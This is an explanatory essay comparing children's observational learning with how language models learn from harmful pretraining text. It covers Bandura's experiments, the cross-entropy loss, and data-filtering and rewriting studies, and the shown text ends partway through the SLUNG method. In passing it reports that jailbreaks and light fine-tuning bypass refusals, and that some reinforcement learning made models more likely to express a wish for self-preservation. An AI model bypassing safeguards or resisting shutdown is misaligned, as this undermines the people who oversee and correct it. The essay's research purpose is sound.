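# How human observational learning differs from next-token prediction on harmful text

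## How people learn by watching and how language models learn from text

Observational learning is learning a behaviour by watching someone else perform it, without practising it or being rewarded for it. Much of the research has studied aggression, partly because the public worried about violent television. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that contain a great deal of abuse, cruelty and crime. If violent television can make some children more aggressive, should we expect violent text to make a language model more harmful?

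Researchers have long been cautious about claiming that watching violence makes people aggressive. *Television and Growing Up*, the United States Public Health Service's 1972 report to the Surgeon General, found only "a preliminary and tentative indication" that viewing violence on television causes aggressive behaviour. It indicated that any such effect was limited to children already predisposed to aggression, and to some environments. Psychologists still argue about the size of the effect, mostly through meta-analyses, which pool many studies.

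Psychologists use the word "model" for the person a child watches. To avoid confusion, that person is called the "demonstrator" below, and "model" always means a language model.

### The Bobo doll experiment

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, tested whether young children would copy an adult's aggression in a new place after the adult had gone. They recruited 36 boys and 36 girls, aged from just over three to nearly six, from the Stanford University nursery school. A third of the children watched an aggressive adult, a third watched a quiet one, and a third watched nobody. An experimenter and a teacher had rated the children's everyday aggressiveness so that the three groups could start out similarly aggressive.

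Each child in the first two groups sat in a corner making pictures with potato prints and stickers. In the opposite corner an adult had a construction toy, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable Bobo doll. The quiet adult assembled the toy and ignored the doll. The aggressive adult began attacking the doll after about a minute. This adult sat on it and punched its nose, hit its head with the mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, saying things like "Sock him in the nose" and "Pow". Nobody told the child to watch, and nobody rewarded the adult or the child.

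Ten minutes later the experimenter took the child elsewhere, offered some attractive toys, and took them away after about two minutes. Every child went through this mild frustration, including those who had seen no adult. The child then spent 20 minutes in a room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, a tea set, crayons and other toys. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behaviour in five-second intervals. They counted acts and phrases copied from the adult separately from aggression the adult had not shown.

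The mean scores for copied physical aggression were as follows.

| | Aggressive woman | Aggressive man | Quiet woman | Quiet man | No adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 5.5 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Boys | 12.4 | 25.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Each average in the first four columns comes from only six children, but the overall contrast is clear. All but two of the 24 children who had watched an aggressive adult performed some of that adult's unusual acts, while roughly 70 per cent of the other children scored zero for imitation. About a third of the first group also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", and none of the other children did.

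Critics objected that a Bobo doll is made to be hit, as Macmillan's textbook chapter *Contemporary Media Effects Theories* records. The scores for plain punching support the critics, since children in every group punched the doll and the groups did not differ reliably. The objection is weaker for the odd sequence with the mallet, which children almost never produced unless they had seen it. For aggression that the adult had not shown, the difference was mainly between children who had watched the aggressive adult and children who had watched the quiet one, so the quiet adult's calming influence may account for part of it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that children learn specific new acts by watching, but weaker evidence that watching makes them more violent in general. It also measured attacks on toys, not on people.

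A follow-up study added filmed and cartoon demonstrators, which made the experiment more like watching television. According to a course reading from Alison, an online-learning site, children learned the cartoon figure's particular acts somewhat less well than those of the live and filmed adults, but watching it weakened their restraint on aggression just as much.

### Four processes

Albert Bandura spent decades building a theory on results like these. Bandura (2001), in *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, divided observational learning into four processes:

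- **Attention** determines what the observer picks out from everything on view. It depends on the observer's interests and skills, and on how striking, attractive or useful the behaviour is.
- **Retention** turns what the observer saw into something memorable, often a rule or a mental image. Rehearsing it in the mind helps.
- **Reproduction** turns the memory into action. The observer tries the behaviour, compares the attempt with the remembered version and corrects it.
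- **Motivation** determines whether the observer performs the behaviour at all.

Suppose a five-year-old girl sees her older cousin take biscuits from a high cupboard. She watches closely because the cousin is older and because she wants a biscuit (attention). She remembers that the cousin climbed onto the chair, then the drawer handle, then the counter (retention). Her legs are shorter than her cousin's, so her first attempt fails and she puts a box on the chair (reproduction). Whether she tries depends on what she expects to happen (motivation). She will probably climb if the cousin got the biscuits and nobody minded, but if an aunt came in and shouted, she may know the route for months and never use it.

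Bandura named three sources of motivation: the consequences people experience directly, the consequences they see others experience, and their own approval or disapproval of the act. Because motivation comes last, a person can learn a behaviour and never perform it. Bandura called this the difference between acquisition and performance, and had tested it in another Bobo doll experiment in 1965.

He also rejected the common idea that observational learning is mimicry. People who watch several examples can extract the rule behind them and apply it to new cases. The girl in the kitchen has learned that a chair can help her reach high places, and she may use one to get to the top of the wardrobe.

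### How a language model learns

A language model's training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers break a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run it through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula called the cross-entropy loss measures how far off these predictions were. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and nobody needs to label the text as good or bad.

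The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It will probably complete a recipe if given the opening, and produce more insults if given the first posts of a vicious online argument.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations in which an assistant answers well or declines a dangerous request, and then on pairs of answers marked to show which is better. Many also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. The International AI Safety Report 2026 observes that capability improvements increasingly come from this later stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

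Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give an idea of the proportions of pretraining and post-training data in *Alignment Pretraining*, though their model was much smaller than commercial ones. They trained it on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Post-training used about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, under one per cent of the earlier 550 billion, and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

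*Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents*, a 2024 survey, classes pretraining as a form of imitative learning. It reports that GPT-3 (2020) was trained on more than 200 billion tokens, while an average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million. Unlike a model in pretraining, a child also encounters language among people who respond.

"Harmful text" includes abuse, such as harassment and racist invective; instructions, such as those for writing malware or committing fraud; and depictions of violence, such as crime reports, war histories and a large share of the world's novels. Developers have also begun to worry about text in which AI systems turn against people. Tice and colleagues include in this category both science fiction, with villains such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its makers.

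Research on television violence applies most directly to depictions of violence, such as a novel about a murderer. The novel contains little usable instruction, so any danger from it would have to come through something more like imitation. A manual for making a weapon may contain no violent character, and the obvious danger is that a model will pass the instructions on to somebody who wants them.

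### The analogy and its practical use

Defenders of the analogy point to the effects of exposure. In *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?*, Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) argue that repeated exposure changes something inside children and at least some algorithms, and that the change can later appear in behaviour. They start from the saying that a child's brain is like a sponge. A child who grows up among people who swear will swear too, often before knowing what the words mean. This is why adults keep war documentaries and pornography away from young children, even though such material may describe the world accurately. On this view, a model's training text needs the same care.

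The Bobo doll experiment fits this argument well. The children saw an act, remembered it and reproduced it later in another room, after the adult had gone. Similarly, training on a text changes a model's parameters, and months later the model may produce something similar in a conversation with a stranger. The children needed no reward for copying, and pretraining doesn't reward harmful conduct either. Models also write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, which is consistent with the analogy because Bandura's observers also go beyond what they have seen.

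The best-known machine examples provide weaker support. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that began praising Hitler after less than a day of abuse from users. Microsoft designed Tay to study the language of the people talking to it and respond in kind, which is quite different from pretraining on a fixed collection of text. They also cite Norman, which MIT scientists trained on disturbing content from Reddit to show that bad data produces bad output. Because Norman was built around such content, it is little help in predicting how a model would behave if that content were a small part of a very large and mixed collection.

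The analogy matters because developers must decide what to do with harmful text before pretraining starts. They can delete it, keep it and rely on post-training, or rewrite it to add context.

Deleting text from a language model's training data is like keeping children away from the television. The developers of the language model Beam removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content from its pretraining text, then trained it further on principles of safe conduct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. Tice and colleagues found some support for deletion. When they removed most discussion of AI, good and bad alike, from the pretraining text, their base model chose the harmful option in 31 per cent of one set of test scenarios, down from 45 per cent.

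The same experiment gives a reason to keep such text. Tice and colleagues gave one model extra documents about misbehaving AI systems, and after post-training it chose the harmful option less often than a model given ordinary text. They tentatively suggest that post-training can more easily suppress a behaviour the model has already seen.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) defend rewriting harmful text by pointing out that children usually learn about subjects such as violence and injustice in a classroom or at home, with an adult to explain them. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to give similar explanations. One page with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the aim of rewriting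 as keeping the useful facts while marking the material as risky or wrong to act on.

Maini and colleagues then compared the options on small models with 1.7 billion parameters. All the models received safety post-training, followed by a round of ordinary training on mathematics problems, which tends to wear safety training away. The researchers measured how often each model then gave in to harmful requests:

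| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |

Deleting all the questionable text made the results slightly worse, which a simple exposure theory would not predict. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful material cannot learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the rewritten pages contained both the harmful subject matter and an explanation of what is wrong with it, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The test also measured how well refusals survive further training, not whether a model picks up violent habits from its training text. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) disputes the premise of rewriting, that the context around harmful text determines what a model learns from it.

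Exposure, storage and later reproduction correspond roughly to the first three of Bandura's processes. The analogy leaves out most of the fourth, motivation, and much of what psychologists know about whom people copy and when. It could fail at four points.

The first difficulty is motive. The girl in the kitchen climbs because she wants a biscuit, and it is unclear whether a system trained to predict text has anything like that wish. The second is consequences. A child who sees a demonstrator punished has a reason to hold back, but in pretraining the punishment is just more text to predict. The third is identification, an observer's sense of being like a demonstrator or wanting to be. The boys at Stanford copied the aggressive man about twice as much as the aggressive woman, and a model may or may not likewise draw more on stories about AI systems than on stories about people. The last is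 the self. A child keeps the same memories and standards from one situation to the next, while a base model can continue a saint's diary in one prompt and a murderer's confession in another.

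## Why a predictor must learn every voice in its data

A base model can continue a murderer's confession because pretraining penalises it for predicting such confessions badly. The penalty, cross-entropy loss, is calculated the same way for cruel and kind sentences. Its formula determines what an ideal predictor would do with harmful text, so it is a better starting point than comparing a model to a child watching television.

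### The cross-entropy loss

The model gives each possible next token x a probability q(x). If x is the token that comes next, the loss for that token is −ln q(x). The loss is 0 if the model gave the token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave a probability of a half, and 6.9 if it gave a probability of one in a thousand. These losses are in nats, a unit named for the natural logarithm.

Now take all the places in the training text where the same context occurs, and let p(x) be the share of them in which x comes next. The average loss over those places is

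H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

and this splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and no predictor that sees only this context can have a lower average loss. The second part, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)], is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies. Training can't change the text, so it can lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) therefore treat minimising the loss and minimising the divergence as the same task in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*.

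The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q matches p exactly. This is because ln y ≤ y − 1, with equality only at y = 1. Substituting q(x)/p(x) for y and averaging over the data gives −KL(p ‖ q) ≤ 0, with equality only if every ratio is 1. The best possible predictor therefore gives each insult the same probability it has in the data, and a predictor that gave insults a lower probability would have a higher loss.

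Suppose that in some context, such as the replies to an unpopular political post, 10% of the real continuations are insults. For simplicity, "insult" and "something civil" are the only two outcomes here. (A real insult takes several tokens, but their losses add up.) The table gives the average loss for predictors that assign different probabilities to an insult.

| Probability given to an insult | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
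|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.692 | 0.367 |
| 5% | 0.346 | 0.021 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.368 |

The predictor in the first row gives abuse almost no probability. Its loss is very low on the nine in ten replies that are civil but 6.9 nats on each insult, so on average it does no better than the predictor in the last row, which treats civil and abusive replies as equally likely. Its average loss is 0.367 nats above the lowest possible. Training removes this excess, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

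After each example, training makes a small adjustment to the score from which the model computes the probability of an insult. The adjustment is proportional to the gap between the outcome and the predicted probability. If one reply in ten is an insult but the model gives insults a probability of 0.1%, the insult raises the score by 0.999 units and each of the nine civil replies lowers it by 0.001, so the ten replies together raise it by 0.99. At a predicted probability of 10%, the insult raises the score by 0.9 and each civil reply lowers it by 0.1, so the changes cancel and the probability stays the same.

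Pretraining involves nothing like approval or refusal of the text. A child in the Stanford Bobo doll experiment could watch the adult and still leave the mallet alone, but pretraining does not allow for such a choice, because every token in the text changes the model's parameters.

By the same arithmetic, the loss also penalizes a model for overpredicting abuse. If only one in a thousand continuations in letters between doctors were an insult, a model that carried over the 10% from the political replies would have an average loss of 0.108 nats there instead of 0.008, and training would push the probability down. The loss pushes the model towards the amount of abuse that each context contains, not towards more abuse everywhere, as a simple exposure theory would predict.

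### How context selects a voice

Particular people write most of the insults in a real collection of text, so a good predictor has to account for who is writing. Suppose 5% of the authors on a forum are abusive and insult somebody in 40% of their comments, while the other 95% do so in 0.5% of theirs. Without any information about the author, a predictor should assign an insult a probability of 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 2.5%.

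Then the author insults somebody. Abusive authors write 2.0 of the 2.475 insulting comments in every hundred, so the probability that this author is abusive rises from 5% to 81%. The probability that the next comment is an insult becomes 0.81 × 0.40 + 0.19 × 0.005, or about 32%.

| What the author has written so far | Probability that the author is abusive | Probability that the next comment is an insult |
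|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 2.5% |
| One civil comment | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| One insult | 81% | 32% |
| Two insults | 99.7% | 40% |

A single insult makes another about thirteen times as likely. A single civil comment hardly changes the chance of an insult, because even abusive people are civil most of the time. After one insult, it would take nine civil comments in a row to bring the probability that the author is abusive back below 5%.

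Keeping track of the author also lowers the loss. A predictor that ignores the previous comment and always predicts a probability of 2.5% has an average loss of 0.116 nats, while one that uses the previous comment has a loss of 0.100. This reduction is enough for training to favour a model that distinguishes authors without labels.

Kang and colleagues write the general case as a mixture:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

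Here u is the next utterance, c is the context, and z is the author's state, including their emotions, beliefs and goals. z is never given in the training text. The formula weights what each possible author would write by the probability that this author produced the context. This extends the forum calculation from two kinds of author to all kinds.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested whether a model trained only on text would infer who was writing. He invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by one author, and trained a small network on them without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at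 the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of what the network wrote was A-type. Although the collection as a whole contradicted itself, the network had learned to keep to one author's beliefs within an article.

Andreas also describes an experiment on much messier data, 82 million real Amazon product reviews. A network learned to predict the text of the reviews without seeing their star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted a good or bad rating with 92% accuracy. The unit also controlled the network's output, since fixing it at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

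As the forum example suggests, a few lines of context change how a large model behaves. Andreas cites a test built from questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. When researchers added a description of a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to give true answers, the figure rose to 58%. When the prompt contained conspiracy theories instead, the figure fell below 20%. Neither prompt gave any information about the questions.

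Some large models can even recognise individual writers. In a comment collected in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous AI researcher janus described giving the base version of GPT-4 the text of comments from a web forum and asking it who had written them. The model assigned the correct name a probability of about 92% for one writer and 6% for another. As someone pointed out in a reply, the first case was easy because that writer had posted more than 11,000 comments on the same forum. Two writers are a very small sample, but the gap between them suggests that a model learns an individual's voice well only when the data contain a lot of it.

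A model trained this way learns when harmful speech occurs as well as how to produce it. It learns how threats are worded, what sort of person makes them, the quarrels where they come up, and how the other person tends to reply. Most contexts in which people use a model look nothing like a vicious argument, so the probability of abuse should be low. But abuse already in the context, including abuse from the user, is evidence that more will follow.

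### Predictor, simulator or agent model

Training a model to predict abusive text could have three different results. The model might become abusive, in which case we might expect abuse in any context. It might learn to play an abuser, in which case the danger depends on who asks it to play that role. Or it might only predict what abusers write, using methods that have little in common with how abusers produce it.

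Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, takes the third view. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two primes and publish the product followed by the primes, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, a person can make a mistake effortlessly, but predicting that mistake requires understanding the person well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who correctly guesses the errors of the man she plays, which doesn't mean she is as error-prone as he is. By the same reasoning, a model that writes a convincing murderer need not think like one. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if models trained to predict text came to think as humans do.

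Commenters on the post objected that its argument does not fully support its title. The argument shows that the training task is prediction and that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but it does not show what a trained model is like inside. The objection seems right, since training on a task can select a mechanism that does not resemble the task.

The second view, on which the model plays parts, owes much to janus, who proposed in 2022 that a base model is a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics. The same laws govern kind and cruel people without being kind or cruel themselves. Similarly, the model is a general rule for continuing text, and the characters in the text are simulacra, which can have goals that the rule lacks.

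Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopt this picture alongside the simpler idea of role play. They illustrate it with twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object normally picks one and sticks to it, but they point out that a model need not have picked anything. If a user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They think characters work the same way. The model begins with many characters that fit the prompt, and each line of the conversation rules some of them out, much as each comment on the forum changed how likely each possible author was.

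When a user coaxes a chatbot into making threats, Shanahan and colleagues think the episode shows that a model trained on human behaviour of every kind can support unpleasant characters. They think it is a mistake to see the threats as the model's real nature, because a base model has no "true authentic voice", nasty or nice. This doesn't reassure them much, since a model that can send emails or move money will do real damage while playing a swindler.

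Yudkowsky rejects the simulator account as well as the word "imitator", because he doubts that a model has a general ability to be anybody, plus some simpler part that chooses whom to be. The forum example had only two kinds of author, so working out who was writing took one line of arithmetic, but he thinks that with every author on the internet, it may be most of what the model has to do. If he is right, we may learn little from the characters we see about the process that produces them.

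Andreas makes the narrower, testable claim that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations shape the text the model writes. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. The product-review experiment supports Andreas's claim, because changing an internal unit changed the attitude in the text. He concedes, however, that the evidence covers only small parts of what a person believes or wants. He also says that his encyclopedia network was not an agent with beliefs of its own, because its articles contradicted one another.

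His account makes the fewest assumptions about what is inside a model, and the experiments support it best. It is also enough to address the question of harmful text, since under all of these accounts a base model can write in an abusive voice when the context calls for one, without having acquired an abusive character of its own.

### The objection that brains also predict

One could object that prediction does not separate models from people, because people also learn by predicting. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander draws on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. On this account, a child learns addition partly because it helps her predict the next word when her teacher says "three plus three is". Alexander calls this a close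 but not exact analogue of next-token prediction.

Alexander argues that calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped the system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but someone working through a sum is thinking about numbers. He also describes a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how the company's model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, which would be hard to guess from the training task.

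*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* offers a translation table between simulator theory and active inference. In the table, the simulator corresponds to the brain's generative model, and pretraining loss corresponds to the brain's prediction error. If the match is that good, a model reading a novel about a murderer may be in much the same position as a person reading it.

Alexander's argument is persuasive about thinking, but harmful text raises a question about behaviour. A girl who knows the playground bully well can predict his insults, perhaps word for word, and if he surprises her, she will predict better next time. Learning to predict his insults doesn't make her say them, so she can become an expert on him while remaining polite herself.

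A base model has no such separation. To produce text, the software draws a token from the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so a prediction of what the bully would say becomes the model's output. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". In his view, competent behaviour in people comes entirely from reinforcement learning (from how their actions turn out), while in present-day language models it comes largely from imitation. The Stanford children copied acts that nobody had rewarded, so reinforcement is hard to accept as the only source unless children find copying an adult rewarding in itself. But the contrast with base models requires only that something besides prediction determines what a person does.

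Supporters of active inference, a theory that extends predictive coding to action, could challenge even that. They hold that the brain moves the body by predicting a movement and then making the prediction come true, which would make action a kind of prediction. But the predictions that move a person's arm are about that person's own arm. Someone watching a film can predict that the villain will swing the axe without predicting that she will swing one herself. The theory therefore still has to distinguish oneself from other people. Next-token prediction makes no such distinction, since the bully's words and the model's own output are tokens in the same stream.

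People can choose to say what they predict someone else would say. Novelists write villains, actors play them, and the girl in the playground may imitate the bully for her friends. For people this is a special activity done for a reason, but a base model produces all its text this way, whether the voice belongs to a murderer or a maths teacher.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

The argument from the loss describes a perfect predictor, which no real model is. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and training averages the loss over the whole collection of text. If the political replies in the first example made up one token in a million, predicting them badly would add less than a millionth of a nat to the average. A model with limited capacity can lower its loss more by using that capacity for more common text. It will probably learn the ordinary internet troll very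 well and the private jargon of a tiny extremist group poorly or not at all. In practice, then, a model learns every voice that is common enough in its data, or similar enough to a common one.

Andreas adds that a model may lose track of a complicated character because it processes only a limited stretch of text at a time and performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. Kang and colleagues describe how models have difficulty imitating people with less knowledge than the models contain, so a simulated poisoner may show a better grasp of chemistry than most real poisoners have.

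A limited model also uses the same parameters in many contexts, so what it learns from abuse in one context can affect its behaviour in another. Training corrects this when the affected context appears in the training text. The loss does not measure behaviour in contexts that never appear there, and a conversation with a new user may well be one of them. Minimising the loss therefore does not guarantee that harmful behaviour will stay in the contexts where the model learned it.

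The target is also the frequency in the training text, which may differ from the frequency in the world. If 10 of 100 political replies are insults and developers delete nine of them, one insult remains among 91 replies, and the ideal predictor assigns insults a probability of 1.1% instead of 10%. Developers can also change the loss on harmful passages, so that a model takes them as input without being trained to produce them. Even an unfiltered collection over-represents people who write a lot online. As Kang and colleagues observe, text records what people say much better than what they do. Many people who threaten violence never carry it out, so a model learns more directly how people talk about hurting each other than how often they do it.

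Post-training has the largest effect on how closely a model imitates people. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. They had both kinds continue real conversations in place of the human speaker, then scored the results on a scale where 1 means that human and machine text are statistically indistinguishable. Large base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of online conversation, and the instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. In one exchange, a person planning a day out was asked how they were. The person's reply was that they were fine, with thanks to the other speaker, and the base model generated a similar reply. The instruction-tuned model's reply was that it was in town for the day and wanted outdoor seating. These scores measure overall resemblance, so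 they do not establish that a base model produces something as rare as a threat at exactly the right frequency.

Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models for this reason, and warned that further training may blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters. They also cited an experiment in which some forms of reinforcement learning made models more likely to express a wish for self-preservation, so post-training does not simply tone down the more alarming voices. According to a more recent account, the persona selection model, post-training mainly determines which of the available characters will answer the user. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that by 2024 the question of what a purely predictive model could do was only of theoretical interest.

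This question still matters in practice for harmful text, because most assistants start out as base models. Post-training can make insults very rare in an assistant's replies, but we can't tell from their rarity alone whether the assistant has lost the ability to write them.

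## Knowing a behaviour and performing it

Someone who can't do something looks much like someone who chooses not to do it. Albert Bandura distinguished the two in children in a Bobo doll experiment published in 1965. He first observed what the children did when left to themselves, then offered them rewards for showing what they could do.

### The 1965 experiment

The children watched a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll. The film had three endings. In one, a second adult praised the attacker as a "strong champion" and gave them sweets and soft drinks. In another, the second adult called the attacker a big bully and spanked them with a rolled-up magazine, according to Psychology of Learning's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence*, a chapter of an open textbook. In the third, the attack had no consequences.

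The experimenter then left each child alone in a room with a Bobo doll and gave no instructions. Children who had seen the attacker punished copied less of the attack than children in the other two groups. The film with no consequences did not have this restraining effect, and *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, a psychoanalytic critique, suggests this is because a child who sees aggression go unpunished takes it to be acceptable.

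In the second part of the experiment, the experimenter asked the children to show what the adult had done and rewarded them with snacks and stickers for each act they reproduced. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook, nearly all of them now copied the adult, whichever ending they had seen. The University of Texas at El Paso page *Albert Bandura* concludes that all three groups had learned the attack equally well. Seeing the adult punished had discouraged children from imitating the attack.

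This result counted against Neal Miller and John Dollard's 1941 theory that people learn by imitation only if they perform the act themselves and are rewarded for it. In their experiments, a demonstrator chose one of two boxes, and observers found a reward if they went to the same box. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, objected that these observers had learned where to go, but had not learned any new behaviour, since a light over the correct box would have guided them equally well. The children in his own experiment learned the attack before anyone rewarded them for copying it.

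Bandura also pointed out that with people, unlike animals, researchers can often measure learning without having the learner perform the behaviour. To find out whether a rat has learned a maze, they have to run it through the maze, but a person who has watched somebody else walk through can recite the left and right turns.

Motive affects learning mainly when people are free to look elsewhere. People who expect a behaviour to be useful watch it more closely and rehearse it mentally, so they remember it better. But when children watched a television screen intently in a darkened room, they learned the same amount whether or not anyone had promised them a reward for imitating what they saw.

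The reward test was a good test of memory because it gave every child a reason to cooperate. But a child may hit a doll for a sticker without feeling any hostility, so the test is weak evidence of who would attack a doll unasked, let alone a person.

### One number instead of two

The share of children who perform an act is the share who know how to perform it multiplied by the share of those who choose to. Suppose nine in ten children could reproduce the sequence with the mallet on request, and half of those do it when left alone. Then 45% of the children perform it. If the ending with the spanking reduces the share who choose to from a half to a fifth, only 18% perform it, although nine in ten still know how. Offering enough stickers would raise the share who perform it towards 90% in both groups.

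Ordinary pretraining teaches a base model only the probability that each token comes next in a given context. The model generates text from these same probabilities, so training it to expect an insult also trains it to write one.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) say in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that the standard training objective entangles the ability to understand text with the ability to generate it.

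The number does depend on the context, however. In the forum example it ranged from 1.7% to 40%, so a model that rarely encounters hostile contexts may be able to write abuse but almost never do so. This resembles Bandura's distinction, except that whether the model performs the behaviour depends on context rather than motive. The experimenter had to offer the children something they wanted before they would show what they knew, whereas a user may only need to paste the first half of a quarrel into a base model to get abuse.

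Post-training adds something closer to a gate, because it can teach an assistant to refuse requests that the base model would have fulfilled. The gate is not very secure. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe how adversaries bypass refusals with jailbreaks (prompts written for that purpose) or a little further training, and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

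An assistant that refuses is like a child who saw the spanking and then left the doll alone, and a jailbreak is like the offer of stickers. In both cases, good behaviour under ordinary conditions doesn't show that the ability is missing. The comparison holds even if the assistant doesn't fear punishment or want anything.

### Training a model to read abuse without writing it

If the entanglement comes from the training objective, changing the objective might undo it. Wang and colleagues tried this with a method they call SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier first labels each token in the training text as high-risk or low-risk. The loss for a document is then

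L = −Σ [hᵢ f(xᵢ) + (1 − hᵢ) ln q(xᵢ)]

Here q(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to token xᵢ given the tokens before it, and hᵢ is 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for a low-risk one. Low-risk tokens therefore receive the ordinary loss, while high-risk tokens receive the loss defined by the function f.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of f. The masked version sets f to zero, so the model gets no credit or penalty for predicting a high-risk token. The unlikelihood version sets f(xᵢ) = ln(1 − q(xᵢ)), which penalises the model for assigning probability to the token. The table compares the resulting losses for one toxic token.

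| Probability given to the toxic token | Ordinary loss | Masked | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0 | 2.30 |

In both versions the model still processes the high-risk tokens as input. In a forum thread, for example, one person might write an abusive comment and another might reply, "That was uncalled for, and I'm reporting you." The masked model isn't trained to produce the first comment, but it is trained to predict the reply, and it will do this better if it represents the comment as abusive. Training therefore still shapes how the model represents the abuse, though only in ways that help to predict the harmless words that follow.

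The experiment used OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion parameters whose developers had released its training text and intermediate versions of the model. Wang and colleagues could therefore take a late version and repeat the last 1,020 steps of pretraining, about 4 billion tokens, with different text. OLMo's original text had gone through a strict toxicity filter, so the model had been trained on little abusive text before the experiment.

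The study replaced about 212 million of the 4 billion tokens, or 5%, with toxic Reddit documents that had failed the filter. Most of this text was not abusive. The classifier scored each sentence between 0 and 1, and only 34 million tokens were in sentences scoring above 0.99. The study compared five models that differed in how they treated this material.

| Model | Not toxic (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) |
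|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalised |

Wang and colleagues used the ordinary loss on possibly toxic sentences for the last model because penalising those sentences as well had slightly worsened its performance. They trained each model three times, with different selections and orderings of the Reddit text, except for the control, which was the finished OLMo model.

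To measure generation, they gave each model 2,000 prompts from a standard collection and used an automatic service, Perspective API, to score the toxicity of what it wrote. To measure understanding, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using only the model's internal state. The probe learned from 8,000 comments and was tested on 2,000 new ones. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

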